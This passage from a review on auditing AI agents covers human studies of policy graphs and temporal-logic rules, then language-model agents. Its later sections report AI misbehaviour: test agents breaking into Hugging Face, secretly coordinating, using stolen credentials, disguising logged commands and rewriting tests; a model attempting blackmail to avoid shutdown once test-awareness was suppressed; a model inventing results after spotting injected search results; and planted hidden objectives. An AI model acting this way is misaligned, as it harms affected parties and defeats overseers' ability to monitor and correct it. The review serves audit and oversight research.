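Boggess and colleagues point out that side-by-side graphs can mislead, because each one highlights what a single robot is most likely to do. Suppose two robots divide their work in one of three ways:

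| Share of episodes | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | sweeps | loads |
| 30% | loads | sweeps |
| 30% | loads | charges |

Robot A loads in 60% of episodes and Robot B in 40%, and loading is the most common job for each. Both graphs would highlight loading, but the robots never load together. An auditor who combined the graphs would wrongly predict that they do, even though each graph is accurate.

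This study also varied content and presentation together. Boggess and colleagues converted the Hasse diagram into a table of who does what and a list of rules about task order, and showed participants these and the three most frequent plans instead of the diagram. The table and rules contained the exact answers to many of the questions, while readers of the policy graphs had to piece those answers together.

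In a second experiment, with 21 participants, the researchers tested written explanations of when robots do a task, why they don't, and what they do next. The new explanations distinguished conditions that must hold from those that may matter, while the baseline merged separate explanations drawn from each robot's graph. Participants answered more questions of all three types correctly with the new explanations, and this time they also rated the new explanations higher on all seven qualities. The "why not" questions are the most relevant to auditing. Participants read why a task had failed on one map, then had to use that explanation to predict what would happen on another, so they couldn't simply copy the answer.

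### States that a summary leaves out

A policy graph can save its readers from generalising if each new state fits one of the groups. When a state doesn't fit, they have to extend what they have learned. In *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019) measured how well people generalise from examples. They showed 147 crowd workers an agent's actions in a set of states, then asked them to predict its action in nine states outside the set.

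One agent chose drug treatments for simulated HIV patients using six measurements, which the workers saw as bar charts. The researchers disguised the names of the disease and drugs. Workers predicted the agent's choices correctly 33% or 45% of the time, depending on how the researchers picked the examples, compared with 25% for guessing. The other agent moved around a grid of coloured tiles, and workers predicted its choices correctly 37% or 38% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Computer models that used suitable examples scored between 67% and 100% on the same test states, so the examples contained far more information than people extracted.

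People can generalise by copying the agent's action in a similar state, or by inferring its goal and working out how it would reach it. The researchers chose one set of examples to suit each approach. In the HIV task, 78% of workers described looking for similar cases and only one described inferring a goal. Workers did better with the examples chosen for comparing cases, which accounts for the gap between 45% and 33%. In the grid task, more people inferred goals. The 20 who said they did so were right 66% of the time, compared with 27% for the 11 who said they looked for similar cases. These groups are small, and people chose their own approach, so the more successful ones may just have understood the task better.

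An algorithm may group states differently from the way its reader would. Some workers thought the grid agent was heading for the centre of the screen, although the instructions said it responded only to the colour of the tiles. Someone reading a policy graph could make a similar mistake by grouping a new state by the car's position when the groups depend on its speed. A good test of a graph would therefore include states from outside the recording and give credit to readers who recognise that the graph doesn't cover them.

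### How much a reader can take in

In 1956, the psychologist George Miller argued that people can hold about seven items in working memory. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) explains that an item can be a whole chunk of information. For example, the letters CIAFBINSA are easier to remember as CIA, FBI and NSA. Grouping an agent's states could help in the same way, but readers already know those three agencies, whereas they have to learn what each group in a policy graph contains.

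To measure how having to learn new chunks affects performance, Lage, Chen and colleagues wrote sets of rules that recommended food or medicine for imaginary aliens, so nobody could rely on prior knowledge. They varied the length of the rules, the number of newly defined concepts and how often terms were repeated. Participants had to predict a recommendation, check whether one was correct, or say whether a change in the alien's circumstances would change whether it was correct. New concepts affected performance more than repeated terms did, and the pattern was the same for food and medicine and for all three tasks.

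*How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018) found that each extra line added three to four seconds to the time people took to answer, and each new concept added five to eight. People answered 12 to 15 seconds faster when the rules spelled out a concept each time than when they named it and defined it separately.

That is a difficulty for state abstractions, because a named group of states is a newly defined concept. A name such as "clear to proceed" makes a diagram shorter, but the reader has to remember or look up what it covers. This may get easier with practice. Each question in the alien experiments was about a supposedly different alien, whereas an auditor might work with the same groups for weeks.

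Longer and more complicated rules mostly slowed people down. They had little effect on accuracy, though it tended to fall slightly as the rules grew longer. The delay is acceptable when an auditor reviews an agent before it goes into service, but not when an overseer has to stop a moving robot.

Smaller explanations are not always better. Lage, Chen and colleagues cite Kulesza and co-workers, who found that people needed a complete explanation to form an accurate picture of a recommendation system. But they also cite Poursabzi-Sangdeh and co-workers, who found that longer explanations made it harder for people to predict accurately what a model of house prices would output.

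The alien rules were also much smaller than some policy graphs. If reading a node took as long as reading one of those extra lines, a person would need about half an hour to read the 534 nodes in the nine-robot team's graph.

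## Do abstractions help people find faults and wrong goals?

In prediction experiments, people say what an agent will do in a particular situation. An auditor looking for a fault has no particular situation to start from. For example, a warehouse owner might hand over a graph of a delivery robot's behavior and ask whether the robot could ever hit someone. One path through the graph that ends in a collision is enough to answer "yes", but the auditor has to rule out every such path to answer "no". The auditor also needs an outside standard for what counts as a fault.

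Finding faults and wrong goals is harder than predicting an agent's next action, and much closer to the purpose of an audit. Delfosse and colleagues found the Pong shortcut by reading a decision tree, but they had designed the method themselves. Only a few experiments have tested whether other people can find a fault or a wrong goal, and none of those described here used a learned state abstraction.

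### Judging whether a short rule is safe

Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, tested people on rules written in signal temporal logic, a formal language for describing how quantities change over time. A rule for the delivery robot might be

$$G_{[0,30]}(d_{\text{person}} > 1) \;\wedge\; F_{[0,30]}(d_{\text{depot}} < 1).$$

G means "always" and F means "at some point", each within the interval in brackets. The robot must stay more than 1 metre from the person for 30 seconds, and must come within 1 metre of the depot at some point in those 30 seconds. If the first interval were [0,20], the robot could hit the person in the 25th second without breaking the rule. A reader who pictures an ordinary delivery would see that the delivery obeys the rule, and might never notice that the rule doesn't protect the person in the last 10 seconds.

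In the experiment, the rules constrained a blue team playing capture the flag on a grid. To win, the blue team had to avoid the red players, who never moved, and bring a flag home. Participants had three possible answers:

- The rule is valid, because every plan that obeys it wins.
- The rule is invalid, because no plan can obey it.
- The rule is invalid, because some plan that obeys it loses.

Each of the 62 participants judged 30 cases and got 45% right on average. Guessing evenly among the three answers would get about 33% right. But half of the rules were valid, so approving every rule without reading it would get about 50% right.

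Siu and colleagues showed participants some rules as formulas, some as indented English text and some as decision trees. The format had no significant effect on scores. Participants tended to prefer the English version but did no better with it, so unfamiliar symbols can't be the whole problem. The complexity of the rules had no significant effect either, though they were all fairly short (17 to 49 symbols). People who knew more about this kind of formal logic scored higher, but the correlation was weak (0.28).

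Like a state abstraction, these rules describe many situations at once through a few readable conditions. But they weren't extracted from a trained agent, and they don't sort states into groups. The task was easier than reading a learned abstraction in that the rule itself defined which plans were possible, so participants didn't have to worry about wrong labels or an agent that departs from its graph. It may also have been harder, because a loose rule allows a huge number of plans, while a graph of a predictable agent may contain only a few routes. Because of these differences, the 45% doesn't estimate how well auditors would do with a policy graph. It does show that people can misinterpret a description even when it is exact, compact and accurately worded.

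Researchers had rarely tested whether people can understand rules written in temporal logic. Siu and colleagues searched for papers from 2012 to 2022 that linked temporal logic to interpretability, and found 25 that claimed people could understand such rules. Three of these cited social science in support, and none had asked anyone other than its own authors to interpret the rules its method produced.

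### Approval bias and overconfidence

Participants gave more right answers than wrong ones about valid rules, but the reverse was true for rules that allowed the blue team to lose. An auditor with this tendency would approve agents that an audit is supposed to stop.

Siu and colleagues suggest that people may look for one winning plan and stop when they find it. That plan shows that the rule permits success, but the rule may also permit failure. People also take longer to process negative information and tend to avoid the extra effort. Siu and colleagues found signs of the same bias in data from Greenman and co-workers, who had asked people trained in temporal logic whether a single sequence of events obeyed a rule. Those people did better overall, perhaps because they had only one sequence to check and two answers to choose from, but they still had the most trouble with sequences that broke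 the rule.

Approval bias matters more when faults are rare. Suppose that 5 in every 100 robots have a dangerous fault, and that an auditor approves 60% of the faulty robots and 80% of the sound ones. The chance that an approved robot is faulty is

$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.6}{0.05 \times 0.6 + 0.95 \times 0.8} \approx 3.8\%.$$

The auditor's approval barely lowers the chance that a robot is faulty, which was 5% before the audit. Overall accuracy doesn't show this. The auditor is right about 78 robots in 100, while someone who approved every robot without checking would be right about 95. Experiments on auditing should therefore report separately how many faults people miss and how many sound agents they reject.

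In this experiment, participants' confidence was little help in telling their correct answers from their wrong ones. They were more confident when they were correct, but only by about a tenth of a standard deviation. The 13 participants who were familiar with formal methods were very confident, and not significantly less so when they were wrong. An organisation that hired such experts and trusted their most confident verdicts could be badly misled, although 13 people are too few to establish how typical this is.

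### Making people show their work

In *STL*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried to improve people's judgement with active learning, in which students do something with the material instead of only reading it. They recruited 55 adults for a similar game, in which the blue player had to reach a target within 30 steps without coming within one square of a red player. Each participant judged ten rules as "valid" or "invalid", so random guessing would score 50% on average.

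In the active-learning groups, participants had to draw routes before they answered. They needed three winning routes that followed the rule to call it valid, or one losing route that followed it to call it invalid. For one of these groups, software checked each route and rejected any that broke the rule.

| Group | Correct answers | Average time | Gave up |
|---|---|---|---|
| No routes required | 62% | 20 minutes | 4 of 17 |
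| Routes required, unchecked | 66% | 36 minutes | 3 of 18 |
| Routes required, checked by software | 67% | 40 minutes | 1 of 16 |

The table leaves out four people who explained their reasoning aloud, and the accuracy and time figures exclude those who gave up. All three groups did better than chance, but the differences between them were not significant. Drawing routes may still help, because with about 15 people in each group, the true effect of checked routes could plausibly be anything from a loss of 6 percentage points to a gain of 16. Even with a 16-point gain, auditors would be wrong about roughly one rule in five.

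The rise from 45% in the earlier experiment is also smaller than it looks, because the score expected from guessing rose from 33% to 50%. The 2023 participants scored about 18% of the way from guessing to a perfect score, and the three groups in 2024 scored between 24% and 34% of the way. The 2024 groups had longer rules, but their results exclude the people who gave up.

In the unchecked group, 34% of the routes broke the rule they were supposed to illustrate. When a rule was invalid, people who wrongly approved it were more likely to have drawn routes that obeyed it than people who correctly rejected it. So some participants understood the rule well enough to follow it, found three ways to win and concluded that it was safe. Others correctly rejected the rule, but because of a route that it didn't allow. Hurley and colleagues think that drawing routes may have focused people's attention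 on a small part of what a rule permits.

This time, people's accuracy did not differ significantly between valid and invalid rules, so approval bias is not inevitable. The change may have come from offering two answers instead of three, from the new game or from the smaller sample. Overconfidence persisted, and no group was significantly more confident when right than when wrong. Participants with more experience in science and engineering were more confident, and this link was stronger on the questions they got wrong.

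### Identifying the agent's goal

An agent may also work exactly as trained and still have the wrong goal. Gyevnar and Towers propose testing whether people can detect this by training several agents in the same environment with different rewards, then asking people which goal an agent is pursuing. Towers and colleagues ran such a test with 100 people in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*.

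The researchers trained four agents to play Ms. Pacman, a game in which the player moves through a maze eating dots and avoiding ghosts. After eating an energy pill, the player can briefly eat the ghosts too. One agent was rewarded for eating dots, one for eating energy pills and ghosts, and one for staying alive. The fourth was penalized for every moment it survived, so it learned to get itself killed. Each participant saw four kinds of explanation and answered four questions with each, choosing from the same list of four goals.

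| What participants saw | Correct goal | Self-rated understanding (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| Forecast of the next 40 rewards | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| Description of the agent's next action | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 3.23 |

Random guessing would be right 25% of the time, and only the videos beat that for every goal. The reward forecasts did better than chance overall, but about two-thirds of their advantage over chance came from the agent that was trying to die. People recognised its goal 50.5% of the time, probably because it was the only agent with negative rewards. With saliency maps, the most popular answer was wrong for all four agents.

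Even with the videos, participants often misidentified the agent's goal. When the goal was to die, they identified it in 45 of 100 answers. In another 28 they thought the agent was hunting energy pills and ghosts, and in 21 they thought it was trying to survive. The agents didn't always play well, as Towers and colleagues acknowledge, and a clumsy agent whose goal is to survive can look a lot like one whose goal is to die.

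Participants' ratings of their own understanding and confidence were poor predictors of their accuracy. They rated their understanding almost equally for the videos and the action descriptions, although the videos led to nearly twice as many correct answers. The reward forecasts came second for accuracy but last for self-rated understanding. With action descriptions, participants who felt "very confident" were right only 20.8% of the time. Confidence was more informative with videos, where "very confident" answers were right 60.3% of the time and "unconfident" ones 31.2%. Towers and colleagues note that Septon and co-workers' and Huber and co-workers' earlier experiments also found poor performance alongside high confidence.

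None of these explanations is a state abstraction, so the scores don't carry over to policy graphs, but comparing the explanations may still be useful. A description of the next action gives an auditor roughly the same information as a single node of a graph, and it revealed little about the agent's goal. A video shows where a series of actions leads, and an auditor can get some of that information by following a graph's arrows. If a graph had an arrow from "open path away from the ghost" to "caught by the ghost", the auditor would have good reason to suspect that the agent wasn't trying to survive. We don't know whether people would notice such an arrow among dozens of others.

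A real audit would also be harder in some ways. Participants had a list of four goals that included the right one, which an auditor would not have. The researchers had chosen the goals to produce visibly different behaviour, but an auditor may face goals that produce identical actions, as in the hallway.

### Hunting for a planted fault

The study closest to an audit with a state abstraction let people search an agent's behaviour for themselves. Amitai, Avni and Amir (2023), in *ASQ-IT*, built a tool for asking questions about a simulated car on a four-lane highway. An expert first writes predicates such as "in lane 1" and "behind another car". Software then describes each recorded state s by the predicates that are true in it:

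$$P(s) = \{\, p : p \text{ is true in } s \,\}.$$

Amitai and colleagues call P(s) the abstract state. This state abstraction is handmade rather than learned, and it serves a different purpose from a policy graph. The user chooses a start, an end and a condition on what happens between them, and the tool plays recorded clips that match. The abstraction helps people find behaviour, which they then judge directly from the clips.

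Laypeople could use the tool after about ten minutes of training. *ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025), a longer report on the same experiments, gives results for 38 people who matched queries to clips or to descriptions in words. On four of the six questions, about 90% answered correctly, where guessing would give 25%. The tool turns these queries into temporal logic, so people can evidently handle simple statements of this kind. However, the task was much easier than Siu and colleagues' because people had to match a statement to an example, not check everything the statement allows.

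For the fault-finding test, the researchers recruited 13 graduate students who had taken a course in artificial intelligence or machine learning. The researchers built a faulty agent by joining two policies. The agent drove its car normally until it was in lane 2 with another car directly below it on the screen, and from then on it tried to crash into other cars. The students watched two videos of the fault and suggested what might trigger it. Eight of them then tested their ideas with the query tool, while the other five used a fixed series of 40 clips chosen by Amir and Amir's video-summary method.

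| | Query tool (8 people) | Video summary (5 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact trigger among their first ideas | 2 | 4 |
| Exact trigger as their final answer | 4 | 1 |
| Average score at first, out of 3 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Average final score, out of 3 | 1.88 | 1.4 |

Amitai and colleagues see a clear advantage for the query tool, but the final answers alone are weak evidence for it. If the tools were equally good and five of the 13 students were going to succeed with either one, at least four of those five would be in the query group about 32% of the time. The change in scores is harder to attribute to chance, since a gap at least that large in the same direction would occur by chance only about 3.5% of the time. But the scoring exaggerates the change. Students could at first earn 2 points by including the right trigger in a list, whereas at the end they had to choose one answer. The video group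 had used such lists more and had started with higher scores, so its scores could drop further.

How the students used the tools is more persuasive than the scores. Six of the eight query users revised their first ideas, and four of them reached a better answer. In the video group, three people who had considered the exact trigger abandoned it for a vaguer one. They complained that they couldn't call up the clips that would have settled the question. One said they needed a chance to refute the idea, and that watching the same behaviour again wouldn't help.

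The experiment made the fault easier to find than a real one would be. The students knew that there was a fault and what it looked like, so they had no opportunity to approve a faulty agent. In blind audits, which researchers have run on language models, auditors also have to discover the problem. The trigger was a combination of two predicates that the tool already had. No query could have expressed a trigger that depended on speed, which was one of the things users asked the developers to add. The first author also sat with each student during the session, which may have influenced what the student did.

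### Training, better displays and queries

Longer training might help more than these results suggest. Hurley and colleagues taught and tested people in a single session, whereas much of the evidence for active learning comes from courses that last a semester or more. They cite a review of 225 studies, which found that active learning improved students' performance in science and engineering. Experience also seems to matter. Siu and colleagues describe research by Vinter and co-workers on another formal language, in which years of practice were a better predictor of accurate reading than the type of training.

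The content of the training may matter as much as its length. People who learn formal methods mostly practise writing rules, but auditors need to practise finding ways to break them. One of Hurley and colleagues' participants imagined that the robot was "suicidal" and looked for ways it could get caught. This is the right way to check a safety rule, because a single bad route is enough to show that the rule fails. The researchers suggest testing people who look for loopholes professionally, such as lawyers, compliance officers and forensic accountants. Nobody in either experiment was trained to look for loopholes, so the idea is promising but has little evidence behind it.

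Changing the display has been less successful so far. Neither English text nor decision trees helped in 2023. Siu and colleagues propose more substantial changes, such as having people compare several rules and pick the valid one, which might make them less likely to approve whatever they are shown. People could also see sample runs next to each rule.

Software can choose those runs so that they show near misses. Signal temporal logic allows a program to calculate a robustness score, which measures how comfortably a run satisfies a rule. For the rule that the delivery robot must stay more than 1 metre from the person, the score is

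$$\rho = \min_t \left(d_t - 1\right),$$

where d is the distance at time t. A run in which the robot comes no closer than 2.5 metres scores 1.5, while one in which it comes within 1.1 metres scores 0.1. An auditor with hundreds of runs could watch the lowest-scoring ones first. *SPECOLA* (2026) describes a tool that applies this idea to robots in simulation. Researchers can use its scores to pick out runs worth watching, and to check requirements that a simple success rate leaves out, such as whether the robot freezes.

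A robustness score reduces the searching, but it depends on someone having written the right rule. If the only rule is about people, a run in which the robot crushes a parcel can get an excellent score. Queries are very useful once an auditor suspects something. If a trigger appears in one clip out of 200, a person who watches 40 clips at random has only an 18% chance of seeing it, while the right query finds it immediately. But queries also depend on the auditor thinking of the right one, and the highway tool allows about 30,000. Amitai and colleagues suggest starting with a video summary to get ideas and then using queries to test them.

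For requirements that someone can write down, it may be better to use a program instead of human readers. A program can search every path through a policy graph for any that end in a collision, and it has no bias towards approval. The auditor would then judge the paths it finds and look for harms that no rule covers. If the graph is post-hoc, the auditor would still have to test the agent itself.

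Whichever aids auditors use, an organisation can measure how often they miss faults by mixing graphs of deliberately faulty agents with graphs of sound ones and not revealing which are which. It would need a fair number of faulty agents for a precise estimate. An auditor who caught 12 out of 20 planted faults might have a true detection rate anywhere from about 36% to 81%. That range would apply only to faults like the planted ones.

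## Can agents built on language models be audited this way?

A language model is a neural network that continues a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers turn it into an agent by letting it issue commands, such as to run a program or search the web, and adding the results to the text.

The state of such an agent consists of that text and the activations the network computes from it. The text can run to thousands of pages, and two runs almost never produce the same text, so an auditor can't wait for a state to recur. An action can be any command or message, so there is no short list of actions to compare. The network outputs probabilities for the next token, not values for whole actions. APG Gen and CAPS both need an estimate of each state's value, so neither would work here without a substitute, such as a score from a judge.

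### How much there is to read

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two people from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done and why. Their report is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

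About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to leave one another messages, and they posted more than 70,000 messages and files. The investigators also had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. Even if the transcripts averaged only one million tokens, or about 750,000 words, one person reading 250 words a minute would need 50 hours for each and more than 30 years of full-time work for them all.

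The investigators worked mainly from transcripts that a text search had linked to the message board. They sorted the messages into categories, counted how many of each the agents sent per hour, and traced messages to the agents that wrote and read them. For much of the remaining analysis, they relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. These analysis agents often managed other agents and picked out short passages for people to check. They produced well over 1,000 pages of analysis, and METR estimates that the computing cost about $400,000.

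The categories resemble abstract states, but they group messages rather than situations. A chart of them shows when the agents moved from asking questions to sharing ways to cheat, but not what an agent tends to do after receiving a particular kind of message. The labels were also unreliable. The classifier confused attempts to trick the scoring program with attempts to tamper with logs so often that the investigators merged the two categories, although an auditor looking for concealment would want them separate.

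METR has other reasons to distrust the summaries. One analysis agent missed a large amount of data for an early chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless-sounding description, and the summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, and METR couldn't rule out that the model had lied in its analysis.

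### From a record to states and arrows

An auditor could reduce a record more systematically by assigning each step to one of a few states and counting what follows. If n(G, H) is the number of times state H comes straight after state G, the estimated probability of the arrow from G to H is

$$\hat{P}(H \mid G) = \frac{n(G,H)}{\sum_{K} n(G,K)}.$$

The sum runs over every state K that can follow G. The result is a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the current one.

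Suppose a programming agent has to make a set of tests pass, and its records contain 1,000 moments when a test has just failed. In 700 of them the agent next edits the program, in 250 it reads more of the code, and in 50 it rewrites the test, which is cheating. Under the chain, the probability of cheating after each failure is therefore 5%. For a hard task with ten failures, the predicted probability that the agent cheats at least once is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

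That prediction could be badly wrong. The agent might never cheat after its first few failures and nearly always cheat after the ninth. METR's findings make this pattern plausible, because the agents that started looking for ways to cheat usually had impossible tasks. The auditor could split "test failed" by the number of earlier failures, but would then have more states and fewer examples of each.

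A separate chain for each agent would also miss what the agents do together, as the side-by-side graphs of robot teams did. METR's investigators picked 30 agents at random and found that a single coordinating agent had assigned work to nine of them, directly or through other agents. A chain for one of the nine might contain harmless-looking steps such as "receives request" and "runs experiment" but omit the plan that connected them.

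The log itself can be false. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents disguised some of their commands, so the log showed one command while the computer ran another. The cases the investigators found were small experiments and easy to spot. Even so, a graph could match an altered log perfectly and still misrepresent what the agent did.

### AgensFlow's policy graph

In *AgensFlow*, Koenigstein (2026) builds a state abstraction into a system that coordinates several language-model workers. One worker plans, another retrieves documents, and others write or check answers. At each step, a router decides which worker to call and which model and instructions to give it, or skips a worker.

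The router doesn't choose from the full conversation. It uses a "folded signature", which Koenigstein describes as a state abstraction:

$$s = \big(\ell,\; z,\; \beta(\hat{c}),\; \beta(\hat{u}),\; \beta(\hat{r}),\; \beta(\hat{e})\big).$$

The label ℓ is one of six task types, such as "ambiguous" and "high risk". The list z records which of seven items are present, including evidence, a draft answer and a verification. The other four entries are estimates of correctness, uncertainty, the risk of contradiction and the sufficiency of the evidence, and β rounds each one to one of a few levels. With three levels per estimate, there would be 6 × 2⁷ × 3⁴, or 62,208, possible signatures. Far fewer occur in practice, and the system's graph had 443 nodes after it learned from 60 tasks about faults in distributed computer systems.

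Suppose the task is to compare two security advisories. At first only the goal is present and the evidence estimate is low. The router calls the retrieval worker, which finds documents, so the evidence estimate rises and the signature changes. The router then calls a solver, which adds a draft answer, and the signature changes again. The router can now call a verifier or skip verification.

For each signature and action, the graph stores the number of visits, the average and variance of the reward, the tokens used and the failures. The reward, which arrives at the end of a run, combines another language model's judgement of quality with penalties for tokens and retries. It counts towards every choice in the run, so a useless step in a successful run looks good until the system has tried enough runs without it.

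The router picks the action with the highest score:

$$\bar{r} \;-\; \lambda f \;+\; c\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1+N)}{n}}.$$

Here r̄ is the action's average reward at the current signature, f is its failure rate there, N is the number of visits to the signature, and n is the number of times the router has used the action there. The last term favours actions the router has rarely tried. Its weight, c, falls as visits accumulate, and λ is normally 0.5.

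Suppose the router has reached a signature 50 times, which makes c equal to 0.7. It has called one solver 40 times, with an average reward of 0.70 and no failures. It has called a second solver ten times, with an average reward of 0.66 and a failure rate of 10%. Their scores are about 0.92 and 1.05, so the router calls the second solver despite its worse record. An auditor would have to apply the formula to predict this choice, because average rewards alone would suggest the first solver.

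People can inspect this part of the system because the router bases its decisions on the abstraction. However, the list of permitted actions also depends on facts outside the signature, such as the remaining budget.

Koenigstein doesn't list transition probabilities among the stored figures, so the graph shows which worker the router favours but not where that choice usually leads. The system also logs each run, so an auditor could count how often each arrow was followed, but many of the counts would be small. If the router had tried an action five times from one node and the verifier had never rejected the result, the true rejection rate could still be as high as 45%.

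An auditor would also need to check whether each estimate measures what its name suggests. The estimate of correctness rises whenever a solver produces a draft, even a wrong one, so a high level partly reflects which workers have run. The graph covers only routing, not what each worker does. An auditor could learn from it that the router calls a verifier on every high-risk task, but not whether the verifier checks anything before it approves.

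Koenigstein compared learned routing with a fixed sequence of workers on 60 security tasks. Three language models scored the answers. Learned routing averaged 0.817 and the fixed sequence averaged 0.749. Koenigstein calls this scoring an audit, but it measures the quality of the answers. The paper reports no test in which people used the graph to predict the router's choices or find a fault.

The rewards stored in the graph could mislead a reader because they come from a single judge and include that judge's biases. When the system started from an existing graph instead of an empty one, that judge's scores showed a gain in quality of 0.052, compared with 0.012 for the three judges together.

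The router's preferences are also easy to overinterpret. The router kept its default solver, which reasons step by step, for only one of eight kinds of task: questions about whether a security fix was correct. Koenigstein suggests that the router adapts to the risk of each kind of task, since wrong answers about security fixes do the most harm. But the reward has no separate term for the harm a wrong answer does, so the graph doesn't show that this is why the router kept the default solver.

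### Reading words from the activations

An abstraction of the record describes what an agent did, but an auditor may also want to know what the network was computing at the time. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) describes a tool called the Jacobian lens, which converts the activations at one point in a text into a ranked list of words that the model is disposed to output, immediately or later.

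To build the lens, the researchers calculate how a small change in one layer's activations would affect the network's final layer, both at the same point in the text and at later points. They average these effects over 1,000 texts, because in any single text an activation might lead to a word for reasons peculiar to that text. The result is a matrix J for each layer ℓ. Applied to the activations h, it gives

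$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big).$$

The model normally uses the matrix W_U to convert its final layer into a score for each token. The function "norm" rescales the numbers, and "softmax" turns the scores into probabilities.

For example, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by Anthropic, how many legs the animal that spins webs has. In the middle layers, the lens gave "spider", a word that appears in neither the question nor the answer.

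Lists of active words still have to be grouped into a small set of states. Typically about 25 words are active at once, and there are around 10⁹² ways to choose 25 words from a vocabulary of 50,000. To get groups that recur, an auditor has to choose a few words that matter and record whether each one appears.

Gurnee and colleagues did something similar with a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. They listed words related to deception, such as "fake", "trick" and "secretly", and counted how often these were among the top ten. They gave the model 40 ordinary programming requests and forced each reply to begin with "I". The words were often in the top ten at that "I", but hardly ever in a version of the model without the training that led to cheating.

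However, the words also appeared in an intermediate version of the model, which developers had trained on documents about cheating but not yet on programming tasks. An auditor therefore couldn't tell from the words alone whether the model had only learned about cheating or had also started doing it.

To test whether the words affect the model's answers, the researchers swapped them. When they replaced the "spider" component of the activations with "ant" and left everything else unchanged, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions that required an unstated step, such swaps produced the expected answer 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The researchers computed the lens from general text instead of adjusting it until the swaps worked, so the objection that a flexible mapping can make any explanation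 fit applies less to these results.

The "spider" component might have changed the answer only because it contained some trace of the number 8. If so, swapping the animals and swapping the numbers should take effect at the same depth in the network. Swaps of the unstated step (here, the animal) took effect about 17% earlier than swaps of the answer, which suggests that the model identifies the animal before it works out the number of legs.

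The results were weaker when the researchers tested whether one word could serve many purposes. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the model's answers about the capital, language and continent, as it should. But of 192 swaps involving countries, months, animals and numbers, only 76 produced the expected answer, or 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swap. Swapping numbers worked poorly, either because the model handles small numbers in some other way or because the lens reads them from the wrong place.

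### Words that don't matter and facts that don't appear

A word in the readout may not influence what the model does. In one experiment, the model read a passage in Spanish, and "Spanish" appeared in the readout regardless of the task. Swapping it for "French" changed the model's answer about the language of the passage, and changed its example of a famous author in that language from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when the model only had to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish despite the swap.

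The readout can also omit a fact that the model uses. When the model continued a text whose lines had a fixed width, it broke its lines in roughly the right place, so it must have kept track of their length. The readout showed no numbers during this task, but it did when the model had to state the length or use it in a further step, such as giving the first letter of the number.

Gurnee and colleagues conclude that a model can carry out routine tasks without the representations that the lens detects. They warn that the lens might also miss harmful behaviour that the model had practised enough. The standard lens covers only concepts that fit into a single token, and its readouts are mostly noise in the first third of the network. Even in the layers where it works best, the words it reads out account for at most a tenth of the variation in the activations.

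Removing words from the readout is one way to find out whether they affect the model's behaviour. In a test scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.5 works as an email assistant and learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. The readout contained "leverage" and "threat", but also "fake" and "fictional". The model didn't attempt blackmail in any of 180 runs. When the researchers removed words related to tests and fiction, it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180. An auditor who had only watched the original runs wouldn't have known that the model behaved well partly because it recognised a test.

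### The model's own written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they act, so the auditor gets a summary of the state without having to extract one. METR (2025) used simple methods to monitor this text and caught models cheating in its tests. The models' reasoning reflected that the cheating went against what users wanted. METR considered such monitoring promising for detecting plans for complex harmful actions.

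One of Gurnee and colleagues' experiments suggests that models do rely on what they write. The researchers repeatedly suppressed the strongest words in the readout while the model solved math problems. The model performed much better when it could write out its steps than when it had to answer directly. The researchers think the written steps replace information that the model would otherwise have to keep in its activations.

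But models can also reason without writing their reasoning down. When Claude Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 at successive layers, although the model wrote only the answer. In another test, the same model received forged search results in which Anthropic had disbanded one of its research teams. The lens showed "fake" and "injection", but the model's reply didn't mention the results and made up research progress instead. Someone who saw only the reply wouldn't have known that the model had recognised the forgery.

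Written reasoning may also become less useful as models change. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that monitorability, roughly how much an observer can learn about a model's behaviour from its reasoning, had fallen in its GPT-6 Astra model. So an auditor can't assume a method that worked on one model will work on its successor.

Written reasoning can also be long or unclear. METR's investigators had the agents' full reasoning for the Hugging Face incident, but found short passages hard to interpret without a lot of context. Reducing each passage to "suspicious" or "not suspicious" gives an auditor a very small abstraction, but its accuracy depends on the person or system that does the labelling.

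Auditors can test whether a piece of written reasoning affects an action by changing the reasoning. Suppose a language model controls the delivery robot and writes "the aisle is blocked" before the robot takes a detour. An auditor could change the sentence to "the aisle is clear" and leave the camera image alone. If the robot still took the detour, it didn't need the original sentence to make that decision.

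### Blind audits

In a blind audit, researchers plant a flaw in a model and see whether auditors who don't know what it is can find it. Marks and co-workers ran an early audit of this kind in 2025. They taught a model that the systems scoring its answers had certain biases, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. The model learned to exploit these biases and hide this. Three of the four teams that investigated it discovered the hidden objective, using training data, adversarial prompts and tools that analyse activations. The fourth team could only send the model messages and did not discover the objective.

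Gurnee and colleagues later applied their lens to this model. "Reward" and "bias" were often among the top 25 words, even when the question was simple arithmetic, and never appeared in a similar model without the hidden objective. But the researchers knew which words to look for. An auditor who didn't would have had to pick them out of a list of mostly ordinary words, such as "assistant" and "chat".

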